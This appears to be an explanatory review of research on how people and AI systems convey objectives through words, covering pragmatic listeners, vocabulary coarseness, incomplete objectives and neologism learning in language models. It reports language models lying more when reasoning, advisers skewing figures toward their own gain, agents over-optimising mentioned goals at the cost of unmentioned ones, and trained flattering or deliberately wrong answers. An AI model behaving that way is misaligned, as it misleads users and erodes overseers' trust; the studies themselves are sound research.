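The researchers then gave the statements to simulated listeners and measured the listeners' average reward over all 84 patches. Picking at random would earn 0, and perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. A pragmatic listener that was told the true horizon did no better (0.93), presumably because people did not adjust to the horizon exactly as assumed in the model.

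Sumers and colleagues set β to the value that worked best on these same statements, which could inflate the result. The effect is small, however, since the listener that inferred the horizon earned between 0.91 and 0.94 for every whole-number β from 2 to 10.

The whole gain from pragmatic reasoning came from instructions. It added 0.42 points on average for the 1,203 instructions, from which the literal listener learns almost nothing about other mushrooms, and subtracted 0.07 points for the 1,569 descriptions.

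In a further simulation, advice also helped a learner that could learn from experience. The learner saw a noisy reward after each of 25 picks and updated its beliefs about the weights. Its total regret was 12.14 points without advice. One human statement reduced this to 10.23 if the learner took it literally, to 9.55 if it reasoned pragmatically but had to infer the horizon, and to 9.42 if it reasoned pragmatically and knew the horizon. About 70% of the reduction to 9.42 came from the statement's literal meaning, and the rest came from pragmatic reasoning.

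Following instructions literally also became a handicap over time. In 57% of instructions, the guide named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, often because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A learner that follows "take the solid green one" literally keeps taking solid green mushrooms even after learning that spotted green ones are better.

### Why people did not exaggerate

A guide who cares only about the tourist's rewards should sometimes lie. In the patch above, a literal tourist earns 0.82 points today if told the truth, "spotted is +1", and 0.99 if told the falsehood "spotted is +2". His choices are partly random, and the larger number makes them less so.

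A longer horizon discourages exaggeration less than one might hope. Over future patches, the lie about spots still does better than the truth about spots, by 0.64 to 0.56. The speaker stops choosing the lie only because a different, true statement does better than both. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a speaker that considered all nine objects at once and always chose its best message was completely truthful. It described green as +2, which was also the highest value it could send. On a scale that ran to +4, "green is +4" would earn the listener slightly more (1.29 against 1.28), so the speaker was truthful partly because the scale stopped at +2.

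The human guides almost always chose true descriptions, even where the model favoured the exaggerated one. The screening may have encouraged this a little. In eight extra trials, guides had to state whether spots or stripes were worth +1 or −1, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave the wrong value more than once. But guides could not exaggerate in those trials, so the screening did not remove people who would have exaggerated elsewhere.

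One reply is to give the speaker a second aim. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, propose a speaker who cares about the listener's beliefs as well as his actions. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* uses a simple version:

U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Helpfulness is the listener's expected reward, and honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In our patch, the lie about spots raises helpfulness by 0.17 points and lowers honesty by 2. The speaker prefers the truth as long as λ, the weight on helpfulness, is below about 0.92, so even a small weight on honesty is enough to explain what the guides did.

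The same work also tested language models in the role of the guide. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were usually helpful. When asked to reason before answering, four of the seven models shifted strongly towards helpfulness. Most of the seven also told more lies, and a larger share of those lies helped the listener. These models are now several generations old.

More recent models still skew numbers when their interests differ from the listener's. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested language models as advisers that gain if the user overestimates a quantity. Classical theory predicts that such an adviser will give only vague answers. The models instead revealed nearly everything they knew but shifted it upwards by a constant amount, which was larger when their interests diverged more. They behaved almost the same way whether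 the researchers asked them to be honest or to maximise their own payoff. Because these advisers were not trying to help, the result is little evidence about cooperative guides. A listener could subtract the shift if he knew its size, but he would need to know the adviser's interests to work that out.

### When the listener misjudges the speaker

Inferring more than a speaker literally says works only if the listener has the right model of the speaker. The loss of 0.07 points on descriptions is a small example. The pragmatic listener assumed a guide who exaggerates when it helps and gives no special weight to truth, so when told that spotted is +1, it still treated +2 as quite possible. The literal listener interpreted the guides more accurately because they had meant exactly what they said.

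Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's (2020) general advice that, when it is unclear whether a person is trying to teach, it is safer to assume that she is not. In the mushroom game, a guide with a long horizon is teaching, while a guide with a horizon of one is only solving the current problem.

Inferring the horizon addresses this warning, and the human data support doing so. A pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.91 for one that always assumed H = 4, 0.83 for one that always assumed H = 1, and 0.79 for the literal listener. In the companion simulations by Sumers and colleagues, however, the listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than the literal one. The simulated speaker was always short-sighted, whereas the people advised tourists with a mixture of itineraries, so a fixed guess of H = 4 was often right.

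The reply covers only the mistakes that the model allows for. The listener can discover that a guide was thinking only of today because the model includes guides like that, but it can't discover that she has mixed up stripes and spots, or that she refuses to lie, unless somebody adds such guides to the model. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding guides who refuse to lie, by combining their speaker with a preference for truth.

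### Feedback in people's own words

People outside such experiments use their own words instead of picking statements from a menu. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let teachers type whatever they liked. In each of 104 pairs, a learner steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see. The teacher then sent the learner messages. Each pair played ten rounds.

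Teachers mostly commented on what had just happened. Praise or criticism such as "not a good move" appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and remarks about what the learner should have done in only 6%. A program sorted the messages, with good but imperfect accuracy. Teachers tended to describe at first and switched to praise as the learners improved. Naming the right action was awkward in this game because each round offered 124 possible combinations of shapes. The mushroom guides chose from menus that offered only nine kinds of mushroom, so the two studies' findings on how often people instruct do not necessarily conflict.

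To learn from such messages, a program has to work out how positive each one is and what it is about. Sumers and colleagues assume that

sentiment ≈ f · w

where w again holds the weights and f marks the features that the message concerns. For "good job", f counts the shapes the robot has just collected. For "top left would have been better", it counts the shapes in the top left corner, and for "I think Yellow is bad" it marks yellow alone. The program then finds the weights that best fit all the messages so far.

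This literal version reached 35% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds with live teachers. A pragmatic version reached 43%, close to the 44% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. The pragmatic version used two rules of thumb in place of the full calculation. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and any feature the teacher left out as less valuable.

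In a separate test, the researchers collected messages from many teachers and gave the program one kind at a time. With descriptions alone, the pragmatic version reached 58%, compared with 50% for praise and criticism and 32% for remarks about what the learner should have done. Descriptions again carried over best to new situations.

The rules of thumb helped most with descriptions, although pragmatic reasoning had slightly hurt descriptions in the mushroom game. This is probably because the speakers left out different amounts of information. A guide who picks "spotted is +1" from a menu states both the feature and its value, so the listener has little to infer, whereas a teacher who types "pink circles" leaves the listener to infer the value.

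Both programs relied on lists of words the researchers had written for this game. *Inferring rewards from language in context* (Lin and colleagues, 2022), which Sumers and colleagues cite, also infers rewards from free-form language, but learns what the words refer to. Sumers, Ho and colleagues tried a neural network that learned from the recorded games without a word list. With live teachers it did about as well as the literal program, at 35%. It failed on descriptions of bad features, which were rare in its training data. SPEAR's warnings about burning hallways describe bad features, so a robot using this network would probably misread them.

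## What is lost when words are coarse

The guides in the mushroom game could state a feature's value exactly, because every true value was one of the five numbers they could choose from. Most vocabularies don't match the true values this closely. A vocabulary is coarse when many objectives share one word. If a guide uses "good" for any mushroom worth between 0.5 and 1 point, a tourist who hears the word can't tell which value she means, so he acts on the average, 0.75.

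Words can also be vague, or mean different things to different people, and both problems are separate from coarseness. "Fairly important" is coarse because it covers a wide range, but a wide range can still have exact limits. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, points out that "above six feet" is less informative than "6 foot 2" but still precise, since it picks out a definite set of people. "Tall" is vague because no particular height separates tall people from everyone else.

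Even precise words cause trouble when two people define them differently. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, recount that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not. The fighter pilots therefore expected no American helicopters in the no-fly zone, while the helicopter pilots didn't think they were breaking orders by being there. This was one of several misunderstandings behind the shooting.

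### How much regret a coarse word leaves

Suppose the tourist has one mushroom in his basket, worth t points, and finds another, worth w, but can keep only one. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The tourist knows t but not w. The guide knows w and describes it with one of K words, each covering an equal share of the scale. The tourist takes w to be m, the midpoint of the range that the word covers.

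He chooses wrongly only if t lies between m and w. The chance of that is |w − m|, and when it happens he loses half that distance on average. His expected regret for a given w is therefore

(w − m)² / 2

Within a range of width 1/K, the squared error (w − m)² averages 1/(12K²), so over all values of w

expected regret = 1/(24K²)

| Words (K) | Bits | Expected regret | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
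| 1 | 0 | 0.0417 | 0.6250 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0104 | 0.6563 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.6641 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.0004 | 0.6663 |

A single word for everything conveys nothing, while perfect knowledge would give a reward of 0.6667. Each doubling of the vocabulary requires one more bit and removes three quarters of the remaining regret. Coarse words work well here because they mostly cause mistakes between mushrooms of nearly equal value.

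Vagueness does less harm than low resolution in this example. Suppose the guide has two words, "poor" and "good", and tosses a coin to choose between them for any value from 0.4 to 0.6. If the tourist knows this, his regret rises from 0.0104 to 0.0129. A hidden disagreement is somewhat worse. If the guide draws the line at exactly 0.5 but the tourist thinks "good" starts at 0.7, he overrates every mushroom by 0.1 and his regret is 0.0154. Both figures are far below 0.0417, his regret without any description.

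Lipman proves that vague language can never work better than the best precise language when speaker and listener want the same thing. If a speaker sometimes calls a man "tall" and sometimes "short", one of the two words must serve her at least as well as the other, so she could always use that one. Why people still speak vaguely is an open question. Lipman suspects the reason is some limit on human reasoning that existing models do not capture. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, contrast his result with a Bayesian account in which vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. In *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, Franke argues that vagueness across a population is natural because speakers learn words and perceive things differently. On that view, a vague boundary is partly an average of many people's different boundaries.

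### Precision that does not help

The formula assumes that the mushroom in the basket could have any value. If t is always 0.5, two words that divide the scale at 0.5 remove all regret, since the tourist only needs to know which side of 0.5 the new mushroom is on. Three equally wide words would be worse, because the middle one covers values on both sides of 0.5, from 0.33 to 0.67, and leaves a regret of 0.0139. The loss depends on the decisions the listener will face, and a more precise description can lead to worse choices. SPEAR's relaxed phrases can work for the same reason.

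The listener's decision also determines how he should use a word. In an example of Lipman's, a driver has to find a stranger, Mr X, among the people at an airport, and is told only that Mr X is "tall" or "short". The driver can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone. The best language puts the boundary between the words at the median height, and the driver should approach the tallest person if he hears "tall" and the shortest if he hears "short". With two other people present, he finds Mr X 58% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Looking for someone of average height for a tall person would be a mistake, because finding someone close to Mr X's height doesn't help him. Acting on the average works for the mushrooms because a small error in value usually does little harm.

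### Many features

Objectives usually involve more than one feature. Suppose a mushroom's value is the sum of ten features, each worth an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and the alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. If the features are independent, their squared errors add up, and dividing each feature's scale into K words still leaves 1/K² of the original regret.

Cutting the loss to 1% therefore requires a choice of ten words for each feature, or 3.3 bits. Describing ten features takes about 33 bits, and describing a hundred takes about 332. A ten-word sentence drawn from a 1,000-word list could in principle carry roughly 100 bits, since each word picks out one of a thousand possibilities. That is about three times what ten features require, but a hundred features would require more than three such sentences.

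A speaker with only 100 bits for a hundred features has to decide how to divide them. Using ten grades for each of 30 features would leave about 70% of the regret, because the other 70 features go undescribed. Using one bit to call each feature "high" or "low" would leave only 25%. Features that matter more should get more bits. A feature whose value can vary over twice the usual range causes four times as much regret, and the best division gives it one extra bit.

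### The best places to draw the lines

The calculation divided the scale into equal parts. In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) show that this division is best when all values are equally likely. In their model, a speaker sees a point in some space, such as a colour or a combination of features, and has a limited number of words for it. The listener guesses the point, and both lose more the further the guess is from the truth.

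In the best languages, every word has a prototype, and the speaker uses the word whose prototype is closest to what she sees. If the loss is the squared distance, the prototype is also the average of everything the word covers. When all values on a scale from 0 to 1 are equally likely, both conditions hold only if the words cover equal ranges and each prototype is the midpoint of its range. The tourist's regret is half the squared distance, so the same division is best for him.

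With two features, there are more ways to divide the possibilities among words. A speaker with only two words for points in a square could divide it along the diagonal, so that each word conveys something about both features. Jäger and colleagues find that this gives an average squared error of 0.111. Dividing the square into left and right halves gives a lower error, 0.104, even though it ignores one feature. With many words, the best pattern is a hexagonal grid. Its error is about 4% lower than that of a square grid, which is the pattern that separate words for each feature produce. Using joint words for unrelated features therefore reduces the error very little.

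Speakers who change their language only gradually could also keep a worse division indefinitely. Suppose things differ in two features, and one varies over a range 20% wider than the other. Two words that sort things by the less variable feature lose 24% more than two that sort by the more variable one, yet no small adjustment to the boundaries or prototypes of the worse pair would improve it.

When some values are more common than others, the best languages use narrow words for the common ones and broad words for the rest. Crémer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about codes, their term for technical vocabularies in organisations. In one of their examples, a general practitioner refers patients to a specialist. Both can learn only K words for the possible problems, and the broader the word in the referral, the more work the specialist has to do.

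Suppose two words must cover three illnesses, one of which accounts for 80% of patients and the others for 10% each. If the common illness has its own word, the specialist has to consider an average of 1.2 illnesses per patient. If it shares a word with one of the rare illnesses, the average is 1.9.

The best code for one group may be poor for another. If a second clinic sends the same number of patients but one of the other illnesses accounts for 80% of them, its best code is different. Using a single code for both clinics raises the average from 1.2 to 1.55. Crémer and colleagues nevertheless prove that a specialist who deals with both clinics should use one code, because any word that only one clinic uses takes up room in his limited vocabulary. They admit that this result is too strong to be realistic, since real specialists can learn more words than the people who write to them. Their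 model's other options are to keep the two groups apart or hire a translator.

The same trade-off applies to words for objectives. An alarm system that serves both laboratories and offices needs phrases that everyone knows, which will be coarser than those chemists use among themselves. Shared words can still be worth the loss. At the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre, scientists and engineers from different areas could not understand one another until they adopted common terms from statistical process control in 2002 and 2003. Crémer and colleagues report that coordination then improved, although their evidence is an interview with one of the institute's directors.

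### Colour words in 111 languages

Colour names offer a test of whether real vocabularies come close to the best possible ones. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, compared the names that speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, and of American English, gave to 330 colour chips. They measured two quantities for each language. Its complexity is the number of bits a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind, and its accuracy is how closely the listener's idea of the colour then matches the speaker's. For every level of complexity there is a highest possible accuracy, which they found by minimising

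complexity − β × accuracy

where a larger β favours accuracy and so produces more colour words.

All the languages lay close to this limit. On a measure where 0 is perfectly efficient, they averaged 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. Small differences in β were enough to produce artificial languages that closely resembled the real ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred how often people need to talk about each colour from the naming data itself, which could make the languages look more efficient than they are, but languages left out of that estimate were also efficient.

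The pattern does not seem to depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game and found a similar balance between complexity and accuracy, which depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) report that artificial languages resemble human ones most clearly when each generation both learns the words from the previous one and uses them to communicate.

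*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the account to names for objects and animals. Extending it to words for objectives is a further step, because a word about rewards has to lead the listener to the right choice, whereas an accurate colour word lets him picture the right colour. The example with t fixed at 0.5 shows that a vocabulary can do one of these well and the other badly.

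### Why a sentence carries less than it could

A list of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, and identifying one of them takes about 100 bits. A sentence conveys that much about rewards only if the listener links each sequence to a different set of reward values. Most of the sequences are gibberish, and the rest are useful only as far as the speaker and listener agree on what they mean.

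The more grades a vocabulary has, the more closely the speaker and listener must agree on what each word means. Suppose the tourist reads every word as 0.05 higher than the guide means it, perhaps because he is used to a less enthusiastic guide. This adds 0.00125 to his regret however many words there are. That raises the regret by 12% with two words, but quadruples it with ten, from 0.0004 to 0.0017. With this error, no vocabulary could bring the loss below about 3% of the original, so the 1% target is out of reach. A speaker and a listener who have never compared notes are unlikely to agree as closely as ten grades of importance require.

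Real vocabularies are also much smaller than they could be. A language could have a separate name for each of the 330 colour chips, but *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, which repeated the analysis of colour names, found that languages cluster at the simpler end of the efficient range. Larger vocabularies may be too hard to learn, or most people may seldom need to distinguish so many colours. Crémer and colleagues likewise assumed in their model that people can learn only K words, and did not measure this limit.

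The closest evidence that attention sets a limit comes from *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), which tested explanations of reward functions at different levels of detail. In the first experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and participants saw a heat map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups. They then ranked features of the grid by their importance to the reward, drew the best path they could find and rated how hard the task had been. The researchers measured the information lost in each map, which they call distortion, as the average squared error of the best guess about a square's reward, the same quantity that determined the tourist's regret.

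People understood the rewards better when distortion was lower. Across 45 participants and two reward functions, the correlation between distortion and correct ranking was −0.83 for randomly placed rewards and −0.97 for rewards that declined smoothly from one square. The correlation between distortion and path quality was −0.68 for the random rewards and −0.63 for the smooth ones. Participants reported a higher workload with more complex maps. This correlation was 0.53 for the random rewards and 0.23 for the smooth ones. The weaker correlation could be due to chance, but the trend was clear in the combined data.

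Some of the maps divided the grid into strips that had little to do with the rewards. These maps could be as complex as the useful ones but had much higher distortion. Such detail takes effort to read and does little to improve choices.

A second experiment, with rewards attached to colours, gave weaker results. People again ranked the rewards better when distortion was lower (−0.47 and −0.40), but their paths showed no clear relation to distortion. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this was because some participants found the best path by luck, and because the map appeared separately from the grid, so people had to apply what they had learned from the map to the grid. People usually have to take the same step when an explanation is in words.

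The study shows that detail takes effort, but it does not identify a point beyond which more detail stops helping. It also used pictures, and people could look at the map for as long as they liked, whereas listeners have to remember an announcement. Spoken explanations probably reach the limits of attention and memory sooner.

### Composition and dialogue

People can combine words, and for a single feature this removes almost all of the loss if both sides understand the scale. A guide who says "62 out of 100" uses a few number words to choose among a hundred grades, which leaves only 0.01% of the original regret. Lipman notes that a person could still state only finitely many heights in less than a century, but that limit hardly matters for a single feature.

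It helps less when there are many features. The guide could name and grade a hundred features in about 200 words, or a little over a minute of speech, but few listeners could remember all the grades and add up the right ones at each choice. A written list would solve the memory problem, and a computer could also do the adding. Neither would help if the two sides understood the scale differently, or if the guide never mentioned some features.

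Compact combinations are also more vulnerable to mishearing. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* models messages in which similar strings are easy to confuse, and concludes that a speaker should use clearly distinct words for things that would be harmful to mix up. A hundred two-digit grades can therefore be worse for the tourist than ten words. A 1% chance of hearing a random first digit instead of the correct one adds about 0.0008 to his regret, twice the total regret from ten words that he never mishears.

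Dialogue works differently because the listener can ask for what he needs. The tourist with a mushroom worth 0.3 in his basket can ask whether the new one is worth more than 0.3. The answer carries at most one bit and removes all his regret, whatever t is, but it gives him much less information about the next choice. If he has to compare the same kind of mushroom with four alternatives, four answers can take up to four bits, more than the 3.3 bits of a ten-grade description. If the guide has gone home, he cannot ask. Dialogue is therefore most useful when the listener has few choices to make or the speaker stays available.

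Repeated conversation can also create new words. Crémer and colleagues describe experiments by Weber and Camerer in which people had to tell each other quickly which picture they were looking at. Over many rounds, they developed their own conventions and communicated better. When the researchers merged groups with different conventions, the merged groups eventually performed as well as those that had stayed together. This is evidence that dialogue can overcome coarse words and differing codes with enough practice. But a mistake in identifying a picture is easy to discover, while a listener who has misunderstood an objective may act on it for a long time before anyone notices.

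People may not ask what a word means even when they can. The Army and the Air Force used "aircraft" differently, and one question about helicopters would have revealed the difference, but the word probably seemed clear to both.

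## Considerations left unsaid and concepts without words

A guide who grades many features exactly can still leave one out, and more precise wording won't convey a feature she never mentions. It also helps little when she can't say what she is judging by, or when the tourist lacks the concept she has in mind.

Suppose she tells him what every colour and pattern is worth. She doesn't tell him to leave a few mushrooms in each patch so they grow back, because it never occurred to her that anyone would take them all. This is an unsaid consideration. She can also see at a glance which mushrooms are a day too old, but when he asks how, she can only say they "look tired". Her eye for freshness is tacit knowledge, which she uses but can't put into words. People in her village also prize a flavour that has a name in their language but not in his. He has never tasted it, so he and she lack a shared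 concept.

In each case he comes back with the wrong basket. To find out why, someone can offer the guide two baskets that differ only in the respect where he went wrong, see which she prefers, and then work through these steps:

- Ask her whether that respect matters. If she says yes, and he then chooses as she would, she had simply left it unsaid.
- If she chooses consistently but her explanation doesn't let him reproduce her choices, ask other people to watch her and describe what she is doing in words he knows. If one of their descriptions works, her knowledge was tacit, but words for it existed.
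- If every description fails and he learns to choose correctly from examples, they probably lacked a shared concept. They can now give it a name and use it in sentences.

The last step is the least certain, since a longer description might have worked. The cases can overlap, because the guide may be no better at describing the flavour than at describing freshness. The test also can't begin until somebody notices the mistake, which is hardest when nobody has thought of the consideration.

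### What happens to whatever goes unmentioned

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much a person loses by giving a capable agent an objective that leaves something out. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's true value U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the world can only reach states s where C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can mention only some of the attributes, and the agent raises a substitute objective that depends on those alone.

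Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would improve the agent's objective, so the state would not be final.

Suppose the agent divides a budget of 10 between x and y. The true value is √x + √y, but the person has mentioned only x.

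| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The agent does good until it reaches an even split. After that, each unit it moves to x does more harm than good, and by (8, 2) these losses have cancelled the whole gain. Anyone who checked early would have concluded that the objective was fine.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so the designers leave both out of the objective. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the true value is 16. It could rise to 20 along the way, at (5, 5, 5, 5), but it ends at about 14, when the agent has put everything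 into revenue and engagement.

The damage in these examples is limited because no attribute falls below zero. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. Second, the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. When both conditions hold, the agent eventually brings the true value below u, however low u is and whichever attributes the person chose to mention. Without compactness, the theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

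Suppose the budget stays at 10 but y can go below zero, as a bank balance can, and the true value is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. The best split is still (5, 5), worth about −0.06, but the agent loses more value as the floor on y drops. With a floor of 0, it ends with a true value of about −1. With a floor of −5 it ends at −32, and with a floor of −10 at −1,024. If the true value were x + y, the agent could move units from y to x forever without loss, because the compactness condition would not hold.

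The theorem therefore depends on trade-offs that get worse the further the agent pushes them. It also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, which is not always true. A shop owner who asks only for higher sales over the next ten years has not mentioned her customers' goodwill, but an agent that needs returning customers has a reason to protect it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent keeps optimising to the end. In the example above, an agent that stopped at x = 5 would have done only good. Marklund and colleagues list this paper among several that discuss limiting how hard an AI system optimises.

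One remedy in the paper is to have the agent keep all unmentioned attributes as they are, so that every gain in its objective is a real gain. If it starts at (2, 4) with 4 units unspent, it can raise x to 6 and the true value from 3.41 to 4.45. If it starts at (2, 8), the budget is spent and it cannot raise x. It is harder to explain how an agent could avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed for it.

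The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective as she goes. At each step she should mention the attributes that are currently worth most to her per unit of resources. At (2, 8), a little more x is worth about 0.35 per unit and a little more y about 0.18, so she mentions x. At (5, 5) the two values are equal, and she stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she steps in. If the agent might waste resources, the best result she can guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

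The proof assumes that the person knows how much she cares about every attribute, including the ones she leaves out. When she has forgotten an attribute, revision helps only if she sees it decline and remembers that it mattered.

### What fills the gaps between people

People who write contracts have the same problem. According to economic research cited by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, contracts are routinely incomplete because the parties make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every contingency takes effort. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They discuss a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. The robot has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, whereas a human worker would go around it even if the contract didn't mention vases.

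A worker knows that people generally don't want their vases broken. He also knows that his employer could make him pay for the damage, and that others may hear about it. Law, custom and concern for reputation supply terms that nobody wrote down. An explanation between people can be short because it only has to convey what the listener could not fill in himself.

The agent in the theorem has no such background. A language model trained on human writing has some of it and could probably say that the vase shouldn't be broken, so the theorem may overstate the danger of ordinary omissions for such systems. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it, just as the model that correctly called walls blocked still walked into them. Custom also gives little guidance in situations new to everyone, where people would have to ask too.

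### Knowing more than one can tell

Asking helps less with the guide's eye for freshness. Several philosophers and psychologists have given reasons to think that much of human judgement is like this. Put together, their claims form an argument that words cannot fully convey what a person of good judgement is pursuing:

1. People act on knowledge that they cannot put into words.
2. Asking for their reasons doesn't bring this knowledge out, because they often don't know what moved them.
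3. No set of rules matches good judgement in every case.
4. A listener gets from an explanation only what its words state.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that people know more than they can tell. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he notes that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he states the rule that a cyclist follows to stay upright: for a given lean, the sharpness of each turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

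One objection is that a person may be able to tell more with better tools. Polanyi mentions the kits of noses, mouths and other features from which a witness can assemble a suspect's face for the police. He replies that the witness still can't explain how he matches the pictures to his memory. That is true, but the police can find the suspect without that explanation. Similarly, a listener needs to know what the speaker values, but often doesn't need to know how she recognises it. The bicycle example also concerns a skill, and a cyclist who can't explain how she balances can easily say where she wants to go.

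The best-known evidence for the claim about reasons is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons from general ideas about what would make sense, much as an outside observer would.

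Critics have questioned whether the stocking study shows this. If people looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to prefer the last one they saw, position affected only the order of inspection, and they were right to deny that it was a reason for their choice. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report fairly accurately on what they are attending to during a task, and less accurately when they reconstruct it later. The guide might therefore convey more if she talked while sorting mushrooms. What influences a person's choice can also differ from what she is trying to achieve. A shopper may choose the stockings on the right without caring where they lie, so an explanation that leaves out position conveys her objective better than a record of her choices would.

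In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that however carefully someone writes down rules for what kindness requires, applying them mechanically will sometimes strike a kind person as wrong.

In an influential reply, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in largely the same way, so there must be some pattern for them to pick up. The pattern could still be too complicated for anyone to state. Experience with machine learning fits this view. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, notes that early AI systems ran on hand-written rules and handled complexity badly, while neural networks can capture implicit knowledge that is hard to express formally. Examples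 can therefore convey from one agent to another what is hard to state as rules. Rules that fail in unusual cases may also convey most of an objective, so how much they leave out has to be measured.

McDowell's own view counts against the weakest claim, that listeners get only what the words state. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that even continuing a series by the rule "add 2" depends on reactions that people happen to share, since any finite number of steps fits many rules. People still manage to convey that rule, and if shared reactions can fill in what an arithmetic instruction leaves unstated, they can do the same for an instruction to be kind. The argument is therefore strongest when the listener applies words mechanically or has little in common with the speaker.

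### New words for unfamiliar concepts

An AI system may be a listener of that kind. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share one. For example, a model's idea of a "good" answer may only partly match ours. The paper proposes neologisms, new words that name a human concept for a machine or a machine concept for people. A new word is also a reminder not to assume that one already knows what it means.

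They consider the objection that existing words are enough, and concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be very long. Someone without the word "house" could still describe one, but would have to do so every time and could not form the word "houseboat". Their case for new words therefore rests on brevity, which still matters a great deal because listeners can remember and apply so little detail.

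Researchers teach a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. They adjust the embedding until prompts that contain the word produce the kind of answer shown in the training examples. In an early test, the model Gemma had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of being right, while ten random guesses would give a 69% chance. Gemma's guesses became far more varied when the prompt included a new word trained on requests for a different answer.

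In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tried it on 100 new questions. They also asked the model what each new word meant, had a stronger model turn its replies into a description, and put that description in the prompt in place of the word. Each score is the share of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples that a method reproduced. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

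| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

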